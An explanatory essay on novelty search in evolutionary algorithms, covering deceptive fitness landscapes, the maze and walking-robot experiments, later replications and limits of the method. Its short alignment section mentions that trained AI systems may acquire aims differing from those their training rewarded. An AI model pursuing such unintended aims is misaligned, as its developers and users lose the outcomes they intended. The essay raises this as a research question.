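# Deceptive objectives, novelty search and whether discovery can be planned

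## Objectives, deceptive landscapes and stepping stones

Novelty search is a method in evolutionary computation, which solves problems by imitating natural selection. Evolutionary programs usually score each attempted solution by how close it comes to a goal, and breed from the best. Novelty search instead scores an attempt only by how much it differs from earlier ones. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, then at the University of Central Florida, introduced it in 2008. They tested it with a simulated robot in a maze, where it produced robots that reached the exit far more often than scoring by distance to the exit did.

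Lehman and Stanley thought the result applied beyond robots. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), they proposed that pursuing an ambitious goal directly tends to lead to a dead end, and cited natural evolution, mathematics, art and technology as searches that keep producing new things without a fixed goal. Stanley and Lehman's book for general readers, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, extended the claim to science funding and children's education. How much of this is right depends a good deal on the meaning of "objective" and of a few technical terms that are easy to use loosely.

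### How an evolutionary algorithm searches

The simplest evolutionary algorithm is the genetic algorithm, which Forrest and Mitchell (1993) describe in *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?* The program begins with a population of random bit strings, each encoding a possible solution. A fitness function scores each string. The program copies high-scoring strings and deletes low-scoring ones (selection), then varies the strings by flipping occasional bits (mutation) and swapping sections between two parents (crossover). The resulting strings form the next generation, and the cycle repeats. The strings can represent almost anything, including a robot's controller. Often no formula for fitness exists, so the program has to run each candidate on its task and measure its performance.

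In *Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell (1995) treats evolution as a search among an enormous number of possibilities. A program's search space is the set of all candidates it could try. In Forrest and Mitchell's experiments, a population of 256 strings, each 32 bits long, evolved for 200 generations. The program made about 51,000 evaluations in a space of about 4.3 billion strings, so the outcome depends almost entirely on which strings it breeds from.

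In most applications, fitness measures progress towards a goal. An objective here means a goal fixed in advance, together with a measure of how close a candidate is to it. The measure turns the search space into a fitness landscape, in which each candidate is a location, its height is its score, and its neighbours are the candidates one small change away. A toy problem with eight candidates shows what can go wrong.

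| Strings | Score |
|---|---|
| 000 | 9 |
| 100, 010, 001 | 8 |
| 110, 101, 011 | 0 |
| 111 | 12 |

Suppose a program starts at 100 and always moves to the best neighbour. Flipping one bit gives 000, which scores 9, or 110 or 101, which both score 0. The program moves to 000 and stops, because all the neighbours of 000 score 8. The best string, 111, is three flips away. Researchers call 000 a local optimum because no small change improves it, even though a much better string exists. A genetic algorithm has more ways to escape than this program, since it keeps many strings at once and recombines them, but it can get stuck too.

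### Two meanings of deception

David Goldberg, an engineer who did much of the early theory of genetic algorithms, gave the word "deception" its technical meaning in 1987. That meaning rests on the building blocks hypothesis, which explains how these algorithms succeed. A building block is a partial pattern such as 0\*\*, meaning "first bit 0, the rest anything". Small patterns turn up in many members of the population, so the algorithm in effect samples their average scores early, then combines the good ones into larger patterns through crossover. According to Forrest and Mitchell, Bethke had already worked out in 1980 how to construct functions on which this process goes wrong, and Goldberg later named them deceptive. *Multimodal Deceptive Functions* (Deb, Horn and Goldberg, 1993) describes their defining feature, which is that the small building blocks lead away from the best solution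 and towards an inferior one, called the deceptive attractor.

The eight strings above are deceptive in this sense. Strings that begin with 0 average 6.25, while those that begin with 1 average 5. Among two-bit patterns, 00\* averages 8.5, 11\* averages 6, and 01\* and 10\* each average 4. The same holds at the other positions. The highest-scoring patterns fix only zeros, so combining them yields 000, the complement of the best string, 111. Deb and colleagues note that in any fully deceptive function with a single best string, the attractor must be that string's complement.

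Lehman and Stanley use the word more loosely, and they acknowledge that their definition differs from Goldberg's. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm "will not reach the desired objective in a reasonable amount of time". They want to locate the fault in the objective function, whereas researchers usually look for it in the algorithm. They illustrate this with the finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart is the direct way to free them, but it doesn't work. One has to push them together first, which seems to trap them more tightly. Someone who judged each move by how close it brought the fingers to escaping would reject the one move that works. Later work adopted the looser usage, including *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), which treats deception as an intuitive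 name for how hard a problem is.

The looser definition covers a wide range of failures. A score can lead the wrong way, as in the finger trap, or it can be flat over large regions and so give no direction. Lehman and Stanley count both as defects of the objective function. A set of functions devised by a researcher named Tanese shows how much the causes of failure can differ. Each function is a sum of 32 terms, and in the version that Forrest and Mitchell re-examined, each term depends on eight bits. Every pattern of fewer than eight bits then has the same average score, so small building blocks neither help nor mislead the search. The genetic algorithm still failed to find the optimum in all 20 runs on 32-bit strings, and its best strings averaged 88% of the maximum score. When Forrest and Mitchell spread the same number of terms over 128 bits, so that the terms shared fewer positions,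 the algorithm succeeded in 19 of 20 runs. The 32-bit problem is arguably deceptive under Lehman and Stanley's definition, though clearly not under Goldberg's. Forrest and Mitchell concluded that several independent factors make problems hard and that theorists should stop concentrating on deception alone.

The argument also risks being circular. If "deceptive" just means that following the objective fails, then the claim that following the objective fails on deceptive problems is true by definition, and no experiment could count against it. Experiments can establish how many interesting problems are deceptive, and whether the share rises as goals become more ambitious. Lehman and Stanley suggest, as a rule of thumb, that it does. Their wider argument depends mostly on this claim, which the definition does not support.

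The definition also doesn't help anyone recognise deception beforehand. It uses "reasonable" twice without giving a threshold, and the surest test is to run the algorithm. In 1995, Terry Jones and Stephanie Forrest proposed a more exact measure, which is the correlation between the scores of a sample of candidates and their true distance from the best solution. If scores rise as distance falls, the problem should be easy. If scores rise with distance, selection will drive the population away from the goal. For the eight strings in the table, the correlation is about +0.24, on the misleading side of zero. But calculating it requires knowing where the best solution is, which is what the search is supposed to find.

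Deception in either sense is a property of a measure of progress, so the same goal may be deceptive under one measure and easy under another. A commenter on a forum review of the book, *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, pointed out that a standard path-finding algorithm would solve the maze, given a suitable estimate of the remaining distance. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) treats the maze as a metaphor for searches in which nobody knows the intermediate steps, as is usually the case, rather than as a path-finding exercise. That seems a fair defence of the experiment, but the lesson then applies to goals for which people have no better measure available. How many goals are like that is a separate question. Calling a problem deceptive also does not imply that another method would do better, since novelty search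 may fail on it too.

### Stepping stones and open-ended search

A stepping stone is an intermediate result that brings the goal, or a further intermediate result, within reach. A search that changes one bit at a time has to pass through intermediate strings to get from 000 to 111, such as 100 and then 110. The scores along that route are 9, 8, 0 and 12. Selection by score discards the intermediate strings that the search needs, and 110 ties for the lowest score in the space.

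Lehman and Stanley also argue that a stepping stone need not resemble what it leads to. They observe that humans look nothing like their flatworm ancestors, and they quote John Stuart Mill on the fallacy of assuming that the conditions of a phenomenon will resemble it. *Questioning Objectives*, the opening chapter of their book (Stanley and Lehman, 2015), describes stepping stones that appear unrelated to the discoveries they enable. The forum review gives the example of vacuum tubes, which researchers in electricity and radio developed for their own purposes and which later became a component of early computers. Someone trying to build a computer a thousand years ago would have been unlikely to start with vacuum tubes.

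A stepping stone can look unlike the goal and still score well, though. The lack of resemblance is a problem only when people measure closeness by resemblance, which they often do because they have no better measure. Whether searchers can recognise a stepping stone depends on what they know. An engineer who understood that a computer needs fast electrical switches would have rated the vacuum tube highly, even though it didn't look like a computer.

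If nobody can recognise the right stepping stones, one response is to collect many different ones and see where they lead. Open-ended search, which has no final goal and keeps producing new things, is appealing because it does this. Lehman and Stanley define open-endedness as the continual production of novelty, but acknowledge that other researchers require more, such as a continuing supply of useful adaptations.

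Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, formally define open-endedness relative to an observer that watches a system produce a sequence of items and tries to predict later ones. Here ℓ(t, T) is the error in predicting item T from the items up to time t, and E is an average over chance. The system is novel if, for any t and any later T, some still later item T′ is harder to predict: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. It is learnable if a longer history always reduces the expected error: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T. An open-ended system is both novel and learnable. A television showing static fails the novelty condition, because nothing is new once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels isn't learnable, because earlier channels don't help the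 observer predict the next.

Under this formal definition, an open-ended system can have a fixed objective. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as open-ended within its narrow domain, even though it was trained to win, because during training it kept finding strategies that were new to human experts and that they could learn from. Lehman and Stanley's argument depends on a different sense of "open-ended", which excludes any system with a fixed objective.

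### What "having a goal" can mean

Everyday talk of goals runs together three activities that this argument has to keep apart.

One way to have an objective is to want an outcome, which only requires being able to recognise success and being pleased to have it. Novelty search is compatible with this. Lehman and Stanley check every candidate against the goal to determine when the program should stop, but the check doesn't affect which candidates reproduce.

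Ranking candidates by closeness to the goal is a stronger commitment, because the goal now determines which candidates survive. Evolutionary computation uses "objective" in this sense, which is why Lehman and Stanley reject the suggestion that novelty is just another objective. They reply that an objective describes a region of the search space where the search should go. Novelty favours no region, and what counts as novel changes with every new candidate.

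Backchaining means planning backward from a goal by asking what it requires, then what that requires, until the answer is something one can do now. It takes some understanding of cause and effect, and the steps it selects need not look like progress. The finger trap shows the difference between having a goal, ranking moves by how close they seem to bring one to it, and backchaining. Everyone caught in the trap wants to get out. Someone who ranks moves by closeness pulls outward. Someone who backchains and knows how the weave behaves pushes inward on the first attempt, reasoning that the fingers will slip out if the tube is wider, that the tube widens as it shortens, and that pushing inward shortens it.

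The novelty search experiments compare novelty search with ranking programs by their closeness to the goal. None of the competing programs reasoned backward from the exit of the maze. Lehman and Stanley come closest to discussing this kind of planning when they describe researchers who train a program on a graded series of easier tasks, which requires working out the stepping stones in advance. They write that for ambitious objectives, these stepping stones may be difficult or impossible to determine beforehand. That may well be true, but it is a judgement about what people can foresee, and it needs separate evidence.

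### From algorithms to alignment research

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Developers usually train a system by rewarding it on an explicit measure. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can fail. The measure may not capture what the designers meant, or the system may acquire aims that differ from the ones its training rewarded. Some alignment researchers work backward from an imagined solution. They ask what a trustworthy advanced system would have to be like, what people would need to understand to build it, and which part of that they could study today.

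Evolutionary algorithms that follow a measure of closeness to an ambitious goal often fail to reach it, because the stepping stones that lead to it do not resemble it. According to the argument examined here, science is a search of the same kind, so nobody can plan its great discoveries by working backward from them. If that is right, and solving alignment takes such a discovery, we should expect research planned backward from an imagined solution to fail too.

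## How novelty search works and where it beat the objective

Novelty search changes only the score in an evolutionary algorithm, so an experimenter can run the same algorithm with novelty or closeness to the goal as the score and compare how often each version reaches the goal. Lehman and Stanley did this with robots in mazes and with a walking robot. The choice of score made a very large difference in one maze and a smaller difference elsewhere.

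### The algorithm

The score compares candidates by what they do, regardless of their genomes. The experimenter therefore first chooses a behaviour characterization, a description of what a candidate did, usually as a list of numbers. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) described each maze robot by the two coordinates of the point where it stopped. The program then repeats the following steps.

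1. Run a candidate on the task and record its behaviour.
2. Compare that behaviour with those of the current population and with the archive, a stored record of past behaviours. Find the k most similar ones, known as the k nearest neighbours.
3. Average the distances to those neighbours. This average is the candidate's sparseness, and it serves as the score.
4. Breed from the candidates with the highest sparseness.
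5. Add the candidate's behaviour to the archive if its sparseness is above a threshold.
6. Check whether the candidate has reached the goal, and stop if it has.

In symbols, the sparseness of a behaviour x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × (dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ))

where μ₁ is the nearest neighbour of x, μ₂ the next nearest and so on, and dist is the distance between two behaviours. A large value means that few candidates have behaved in a similar way.

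Suppose the goal is at (8, 10), just behind a wall, and four robots have finished their runs. The archive holds two earlier stopping points, (5, 6) and (8, 2), and k is 2.

| Robot | Stopping point | Distance to goal | Distances to two nearest neighbours | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 8) | 2 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| B | (8, 7) | 3 | 1 and 1 | 1.0 |
| C | (8, 6) | 4 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| D | (2, 2) | 10 | 5 and 6 | 5.5 |

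Robot A is stuck against the wall, 2 units from the goal. A fitness function that rewards closeness ranks A first and D last, so the next generation consists mostly of slightly altered copies of A, which tend to run into the same wall. Novelty search ranks D first, because even its nearest neighbours, the two archived points, are 5 and 6 units away. The novelty score doesn't measure whether D is on the way to the goal, and it may not be, but D's offspring start from a robot that has reached somewhere new.

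If the archive threshold is 4, D's stopping point goes into the archive. After a new generation replaces D, a descendant that stops at the same place scores at most 2.5, because its nearest neighbour is 0 units away and the next is at most 5. The reward for reaching any particular place therefore fades, and only robots that stop somewhere else can score as well as D did.

Lehman and Stanley set k to 15 and adjusted the archive threshold automatically. It began at 3 units, fell by 5% if 2,500 evaluations passed without a new entry, and rose by 20% if more than four candidates entered in that time. Every candidate also had a 0.1% chance of entering the archive regardless of its score.

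Later work suggests that most of these details can vary. In *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (2015), Gomes, Mariano and Christensen tested several values of k and several kinds of archive on six mazes, with 180 runs for each combination. With every kind of archive, setting k to 15 gave the best success rate or one statistically indistinguishable from it. An archive of randomly chosen candidates worked better overall than one reserved for the most novel, and covered the mazes more evenly. With a small k, the search did about as well with no archive at all. Lehman and Stanley had already found that they could cap the archive at 250 entries, discarding the oldest, and still solve their harder maze in all 40 runs. The original method is still in use, and *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* (2026) defines the score and the archive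 threshold in essentially the same way.

### The maze experiment

The robot in the original experiment had six rangefinders, which measured the distance to the nearest wall in six directions, and four radar sensors, which indicated the rough direction of the goal. A neural network used these readings to control the robot's steering and speed. The robot had 400 time steps, and it succeeded if it finished within 5 units of the goal.

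Lehman and Stanley evolved the networks with NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), an algorithm that starts with small networks, gradually adds units and connections, and makes each network compete mainly with others of similar structure. They ran it with three scores. The fitness score was 300 minus the robot's final distance from the goal, the novelty score was sparseness, and a control condition gave every robot a random score. All other NEAT settings were identical. Each condition had 40 runs per maze, each with a population of 250 and a limit of 250,000 evaluations.

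The medium maze had dead ends along a winding route. In the hard maze, the robot had to move well away from the goal before reaching it, and a dead end lay close to the goal.

| | Novelty | Fitness | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze, mean evaluations to solve | 18,274 | 56,334 | – |
| Hard maze, runs solved | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

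In the medium maze, fitness-based search, which ranked robots by closeness to the goal, succeeded in every run, unlike search with random scores. But it took about three times as many evaluations as novelty search. The number of evaluations varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 20,447 for novelty search and 48,705 for fitness-based search. In the hard maze, ranking robots by closeness worked no better than ranking them at random. It succeeded in three runs, or four according to one passage of the 2011 paper. Novelty search solved the hard maze in all but one run, and needed 35,109 evaluations on average when it succeeded.

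The random condition rules out the explanation that fitness failed only because it was too selective. If that were true, any relaxation of selection should have helped. Random scores relax it completely, yet runs that used them solved the hard maze only four times. Novelty search must therefore have done more than let the population drift.

Lehman and Stanley found that, in typical runs, robots selected for fitness ended up clustered around the dead ends, while those selected for novelty ended up spread fairly evenly through the maze. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* reruns the experiment and describes the same failure over time. On the hard maze, selection for closeness quickly produced robots that scored about 260 out of 300, roughly 40 units from the goal. Improvement then stopped because the robots had reached the dead end in the upper right corner, and every way out of it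 lowered their score.

Novelty search still used some information about the goal. Every robot had radar that pointed towards the goal, whichever score the program used, so a network could evolve to steer by it. Describing a robot by its stopping point also builds in some knowledge of the task. Lehman and Stanley chose that description because what matters in a maze is where the robot ends up, and a robot that reaches the goal will usually count as novel under it. They removed the ranking of robots by closeness to the goal. The experiment is good evidence against that ranking in the hard maze, but much weaker evidence about how well a search would do with no knowledge of the task.

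### Reruns by other researchers

Lehman and Stanley report that the roboticist Jean-Baptiste Mouret replicated the result in 2009, at another laboratory and with a different evolutionary algorithm. His algorithm started from random networks rather than minimal ones and lacked NEAT's mechanism for protecting unusual structures. Selection for novelty alone again found solutions fastest, although combining novelty with fitness produced more exact ones.

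*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* repeated the experiment on a larger scale, using NEAT and 100 runs per method. Novelty search solved the hard maze 93 times, with less than a third of the evaluations originally allowed. On a harder maze, with more dead ends and a longer route, it succeeded 85 times, while selection for closeness to the goal never succeeded.

The margin was smaller in *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Herel, Zogatova and colleagues, 2022), which rebuilt the mazes and replaced NEAT with a simpler method. The networks had a fixed structure, and the program copied the best tenth of each generation and added random noise to the rest. In 50 runs per condition, novelty search solved the hard maze 23 times, and fitness-based search never solved it. On a third maze that combined the difficulties of the other two, novelty search succeeded 14 times and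 fitness-based search never did. Both methods solved the medium maze every time, in an average of 10.4 generations for novelty search and 17.6 for fitness-based search.

Novelty search's advantage over objective-based search has held up well, but its size depends on the set-up. Herel and colleagues' success rate of 46% on the hard maze was far below the original 39 out of 40. The absence of NEAT probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because Gomes and colleagues found that a plain genetic algorithm with a fixed network did about as well as NEAT when each used its best mutation rate, provided that the experimenter had chosen a suitable network. Herel and colleagues also changed the robot's sensors and the way it moved.

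They also tested their own alternative, which they called Sugar Search. The program scatters small rewards at random over the maze, and only the first robot to reach each one collects it. This needs no archive and no calculation of distances between behaviours. It solved the hard maze in 35 of 50 runs, significantly more than novelty search, and the third maze in 24. Robots collect more rewards by going where others have not yet been, which in a maze is much the same as being different, although the program never rewards difference directly. The exact formula for sparseness seems to matter less than having some pressure on the population to spread out.

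Deceptive mazes remain a standard test. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) uses them as a benchmark and again describes each robot's behavior by where it finishes.

### The walking robot

A maze makes it easy to show that distance can mislead, because the designer can put walls wherever they will mislead the search most. Lehman and Stanley therefore also tried to make a simulated two-legged robot walk as far as possible in 15 seconds, a task other researchers already considered hard.

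The robot had hips, knees and small spherical feet, but no ankles and almost no torso to help it balance. Its neural network received only two inputs, which signalled whether each foot was touching the ground, so it had no direct information about whether the robot was upright. A run ended early if the robot fell. Researchers often make such tasks easier by forcing the legs to move symmetrically or in a regular rhythm, but Lehman and Stanley used no such constraints.

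Almost every early controller makes the robot fall over at once, so distance travelled is a poor guide. Lehman and Stanley point out that a fitness function based on distance can reward the robot that falls furthest, and that falling further is unlikely to lead to walking. A controller that swings the robot's legs rhythmically does part of what walking requires, but if the robot topples early, the controller scores badly and the program discards it.

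Fitness in this experiment was the square of the distance travelled. For novelty, the program recorded the position of the robot's centre of mass once a second, so two robots could count as different even if they ended in the same place. The results over 50 runs of each method were as follows.

| | Novelty | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance of best walker per run | 4.04 m | 2.88 m |
| Standard deviation | 2.57 m | 1.04 m |
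| Best walker in any run | 13.7 m | 6.8 m |

Novelty search was ahead on average from the beginning of the runs, even though the fitness runs rewarded distance directly. Only three of the 50 fitness runs produced a robot that walked more than 4 metres. About 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the fitness runs settled on robots that took fewer than four steps.

This result is more modest than the one from the hard maze. Novelty search improved the mean distance by about 40%, and its runs were much less consistent. The comparison is also less well controlled, because the novelty score used the robot's position at every second, whereas the fitness score used only the start and the end. Lehman and Stanley reply that a fitness function could not have used the extra information without favouring a particular style of walking. Their defence is reasonable, but some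 of the advantage may still have come from the more detailed description of behaviour.

Novelty and the objective were probably also less independent here than in the maze. The robot started on open ground, so once earlier robots had fallen over in every direction near the starting point, the obvious way to leave a new trail of positions was to travel further, which was also the objective. The experiment shows that selecting for novelty can, surprisingly, produce robots that travel further than selecting for distance does. It is weaker evidence that a search can succeed when novelty has little to do with the goal.

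In a 2011 book chapter, Lehman and Stanley also cite successes on quite different problems: a search for hidden bugs in models of software, networks that learn from experience, and a standard test in which a program guides an artificial ant. But most work on novelty search has been in robotics, as Gomes and colleagues note in their literature survey.

### 360 random mazes

Two hand-drawn mazes cannot show how often objectives mislead, so for the same chapter Lehman and Stanley generated 360 mazes at random. The generator repeatedly divided an empty area with a wall that had a single gap, then placed the start and the goal at random. They measured difficulty by the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and sampled four mazes for each length from about 10 to 100 squares.

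They also replaced the neural networks with genetic programming, which evolves small computer programs. Each program could move the robot forward, turn it left or right, and test whether a wall was directly ahead and whether the goal was roughly ahead. The robot ran its program repeatedly for 200 time steps. Each method had ten runs on every maze, with a population of 500 and up to 600 generations, and random selection again served as a control.

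Novelty search solved significantly more of the mazes than fitness-based or random selection, and it gained more from extra generations. Lehman and Stanley suggest that fitness-based selection wasted many evaluations trying to escape from dead ends, while random selection wasted many on programs that did the same thing as earlier ones.

All three methods did worse as the shortest route grew longer, and none of them reliably solved more than a few of the mazes with routes longer than 80 squares. Route length accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in success for each method. The time limit may explain some of this decline, because a robot had 200 steps in every maze and a long route with many turns left little room for error. Lehman and Stanley accept that dropping the objective did not make distant goals reachable. They take this as tentative support for the view that, beyond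 a certain difficulty, aiming at a specific goal from a random starting point may be futile for any method.

This experiment comes closest to testing their rule of thumb that objectives become more deceptive as they become more ambitious, but it supports the rule only in part. If longer routes made closeness a worse guide, fitness should fall further behind novelty search as the mazes got harder. The statistical test they report compares the heights of the lines fitted to each method's results, so it shows that novelty search did better at a given level of difficulty, but not that its lead widened. The experiment does establish that the advantage extends to mazes nobody designed to be deceptive, which the two original mazes could not show.

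In their longer 2011 paper, Lehman and Stanley say that readers should not conclude that novelty search is "better" than search with an objective. They see the results as evidence that a search can use information besides progress towards the goal.

### Why a search without a goal can arrive at one

Lehman and Stanley use the idea of stepping stones, the behaviours that lead to the goal, to explain why the program finds the exit more often when it gets no credit for approaching it. Nobody can tell in advance which behaviours these are, so novelty search breeds from any that are sufficiently different. In the hard maze, a robot that heads away from the goal towards the open route scores badly on closeness, so selection by fitness removes it. Novelty search keeps it if it is among the first to get that far. The even spread of stopping points fits this explanation.

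Novelty works as a substitute only when a stepping stone shows up as a difference in recorded behaviour. A robot might evolve a useful way of turning corners but still stop in a part of the maze where many other robots have stopped. Its novelty score would be no higher than that of a robot that reached the same spot by accident.

Lehman and Stanley argue that a search for novelty need not wander forever, even though there are endless ways to be different, because many genomes produce the same behaviour. NEAT can always add another connection, so the number of possible networks has no limit. But every robot has to stop somewhere inside the maze, and all the networks that lead to one stopping point count as a single behaviour. The hard maze measures 200 by 200 units, and a robot succeeds if it stops within 5 units of the goal. The maze's area is therefore only about 500 times that of the target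 zone, which novelty search took some 35,000 evaluations on average to find. A search that spreads steadily through a space of that size has a good chance of hitting the target. The robots still have to evolve the ability to get around, and random selection usually failed at that within 250,000 evaluations.

Simple behaviours also run out. Early robots in a maze do nothing, run in circles or drive into the nearest wall. Lehman and Stanley observe that driving into a different wall is rewarded at first, but once the robots have hit all the walls within easy reach, they can only score well by avoiding them. Similarly, the walking robot runs out of new ways to fall over, and then it has to stay upright to do something new. On this account, the search produces skills because robots eventually need them to behave in new ways.

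Lehman and Stanley think NEAT strengthens this effect, because it tries small networks before large ones and so tends to discover simple behaviours first. As evidence, they cite the sizes of the networks. In the medium maze, successful networks averaged about 25 connections under novelty search and 67 under fitness, and in the walking task the best networks averaged 88 and 273. But Gomes and colleagues got equally good results from networks that never grew, so growth cannot be essential in mazes. The rest of the explanation doesn't depend on growth, because even among networks of a fixed size, once robots have occupied all the easy places, only those that can reach the harder ones score well.

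How far the explanation extends beyond robots depends on how quickly a search runs out of uninteresting behaviours. In their 2008 paper, Lehman and Stanley suggested evolving a draughts player against a world-class opponent by rewarding it for losing in new ways, expecting that it would eventually exhaust the ways of losing and start to win. But there are vastly more ways to lose a game of draughts than places to stop in a small maze, too many for any search to try one by one. The suggestion could work only if the behaviour characterization grouped most of those losses together and kept apart the few that reflect better play, which would take a fair amount of knowledge about draughts. In the maze, the outer walls did much to limit the number of possible stopping points. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of those walls, novelty search lost almost all of its advantage.

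## When ignoring the goal fails, and methods that use both novelty and the goal

Lehman and Stanley tested the hard maze with two of its outer walls removed, so that a robot could drive out into empty space and keep going. They ran each method 100 times. Novelty search solved this version 5 times and selection by closeness to the goal solved it twice, which is not a significant difference. In the enclosed maze, novelty search had failed only once in 40 runs.

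The robot, the goal and the route between them were unchanged, but the robot could now leave the maze, which made it much easier to do something new. The easily reached stopping places run out in a closed maze, but once a robot can leave, any small change of heading gives it a new one outside, and novelty search rewards that as much as progress through the maze. Lehman and Stanley had predicted this. They also note that rewarding closeness to the goal did no better, so the result gives no reason to go back to it.

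It limits how far the enclosed maze can model discovery. Many ambitious problems are probably more like the open maze, with endless ways to be different that have nothing to do with the goal. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* reports that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains". Lehman and Stanley give the example of pattern classification, in which a program assigns inputs to categories. No walls or laws of physics restrict what such a program can do, so a search for new ways of classifying could keep producing useless ones.

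### What the behaviour characterization has to capture

Walls can keep a search away from useless novelty, and so can a well-chosen behaviour characterization. Lehman and Stanley varied their characterization in three ways, all in the enclosed hard maze.

They first lengthened the description of each robot's behavior by recording its position at up to 200 moments during its run, instead of only where it stopped. This gave up to 400 numbers per robot. The search still solved the maze about as quickly as before, even though it could now count trivially different paths as new.

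They then made it coarser by laying a grid over the maze and treating all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. They tried 24 grids, the coarsest with only four squares, and ran the search 40 times on each. Only 4 of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations. The search was slowest on a grid with 16 squares, where it took 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times the original figure.

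The third change was to describe each robot by its fitness, so that the search rewarded unusual distances from the goal. Success fell to only 11 of 40 runs, although this was still significantly better than selecting for closeness to the goal.

The difference comes from which robots each description treats as the same, not from the amount of detail, since distance can take far more values than a 16-square grid has squares. When only distance is recorded, a robot in a dead end 40 units from the goal counts as the same as one 40 units away on the open route. Once the search has produced many dead-end robots at that distance, a robot on the open route gets little credit for reaching it. A grid groups only robots that stopped near each other, which usually have similar prospects.

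Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, defined similar prospects precisely. Suppose a genome x reproduces by mutation alone for K generations. Its descendant fitness probability, D(x, f, K), is the chance that the descendant has fitness f. If two genomes have the same value for every f and K, exploring from both is redundant, so a good characterization treats them as one behaviour. If their values differ widely, the characterization should keep them apart, because otherwise the search may pass over a promising genome whose behaviour resembles one already in the archive.

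They tested this on a grid of 100 by 100 squares. Each genome consisted of four points that started in one corner, and the goal was to get the first point to the opposite corner. The other three points did not affect success.

| Behaviour characterization | Result over 70 runs |
|---|---|
| All four points | 29 runs failed within 2 million evaluations |
| The relevant point only | 63,440 evaluations on average |
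| The relevant point, with the grid folded along the diagonal from start to goal | 27,427 evaluations on average |
| The relevant point, with the grid folded along the other diagonal | 64 runs failed within 2 million evaluations |

Folding the grid means treating each square and its mirror image as the same behaviour. Folding along the diagonal from start to goal merges squares that, by symmetry, offer the same chance of reaching the goal, and the search takes less than half as long. Folding along the other diagonal leaves just as few behaviours, but it merges the goal with the starting corner, so the search rewards reaching the goal no more than staying at the start.

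Kistemaker and Whiteson also offer a reason why recording 400 numbers did so little harm. In the hard maze, a robot's earlier positions correlate strongly with its final one, so recording them adds little information. They found no difference there between recording eight positions and one. In the medium maze the correlation was weaker, and the extra positions slowed the search. But in a third, star-shaped maze, recording eight positions helped considerably. They suspected this was because many different robots got stuck at almost the same point in its narrow corridors, though they could not fully explain the result.

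Experimenters can't calculate descendant fitness probability when designing a characterization, because they would need to know the fitness of everything the search might find, so they have to use their judgement. According to *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021), they must tailor the behaviour space to the problem using prior knowledge of the system and the task. *Agent Spaces* (2021) is more critical, and argues that both what novelty search explores and the reward it achieves depend on the practitioner's beliefs.

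Kistemaker and Whiteson concluded that finding a good characterization may be as hard as solving the original problem, and that novelty search relies on knowledge closely connected to fitness. This seems right, but novelty search needs weaker knowledge than a good fitness function does. The experimenter has to know which features of behaviour affect success, but not how they affect it. For example, an experimenter can easily see that position matters in a maze without realizing that the robot has to begin by moving away from the goal.

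### Uniform sampling

Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty search*, analysed the method's long-run behaviour theoretically. As Misra and Ray (2022) summarise it in *Particle Swarm Optimization based on Novelty Search*, novelty search eventually behaves like a uniform random search of the behaviour space. This happens because the program keeps breeding from candidates in thinly populated regions, and their offspring fill the gaps, so the density evens out over time.

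Sampling behaviours uniformly is very different from picking genomes at random. Most random networks drive a robot into the nearest wall, so random genomes keep producing the same few behaviours. Novelty search samples rare behaviours as often as common ones, and in a deceptive maze the solution is a rare behaviour.

The account also explains the failures. If a search samples evenly, its chance of hitting the target on any one attempt is roughly the target's share of the reachable space. In the enclosed maze, that share is about 1 in 500. If robots could reach an area ten times as wide and ten times as long, it would drop to about 1 in 50,000. Each irrelevant feature in the characterization lowers the chance further, as the grid experiment with three useless points shows. The 400-number description is not an exception. A robot cannot jump from one side of the maze to the other between measurements,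 so its possible paths occupy a tiny part of the space of all 400-number lists.

A run may end long before the sampling becomes even, and what happens before then probably matters more in practice. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) also found that even after the search has reached the edges of the behaviour space, it keeps producing genomes whose mutated offspring are spread widely and evenly over the possible behaviours. Uniform random sampling would not have this benefit, because each draw would be independent of the last.

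### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

In their 2011 book chapter, Lehman and Stanley also cite a theorem by David Wolpert and William Macready. They argue that it shows no general cure for deception can exist, and that anyone who accepts this should consider searches without a fixed objective.

According to the no-free-lunch theorem, all search algorithms that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well on average across every possible way of assigning scores to candidates. For example, suppose exactly one of three candidates is the solution, and each is equally likely to be it. Whatever order an algorithm tries them in, it is equally likely to succeed on the first, second or third attempt, so it needs two attempts on average. Choosing the order carefully helps only if one candidate is more likely than another to be the solution.

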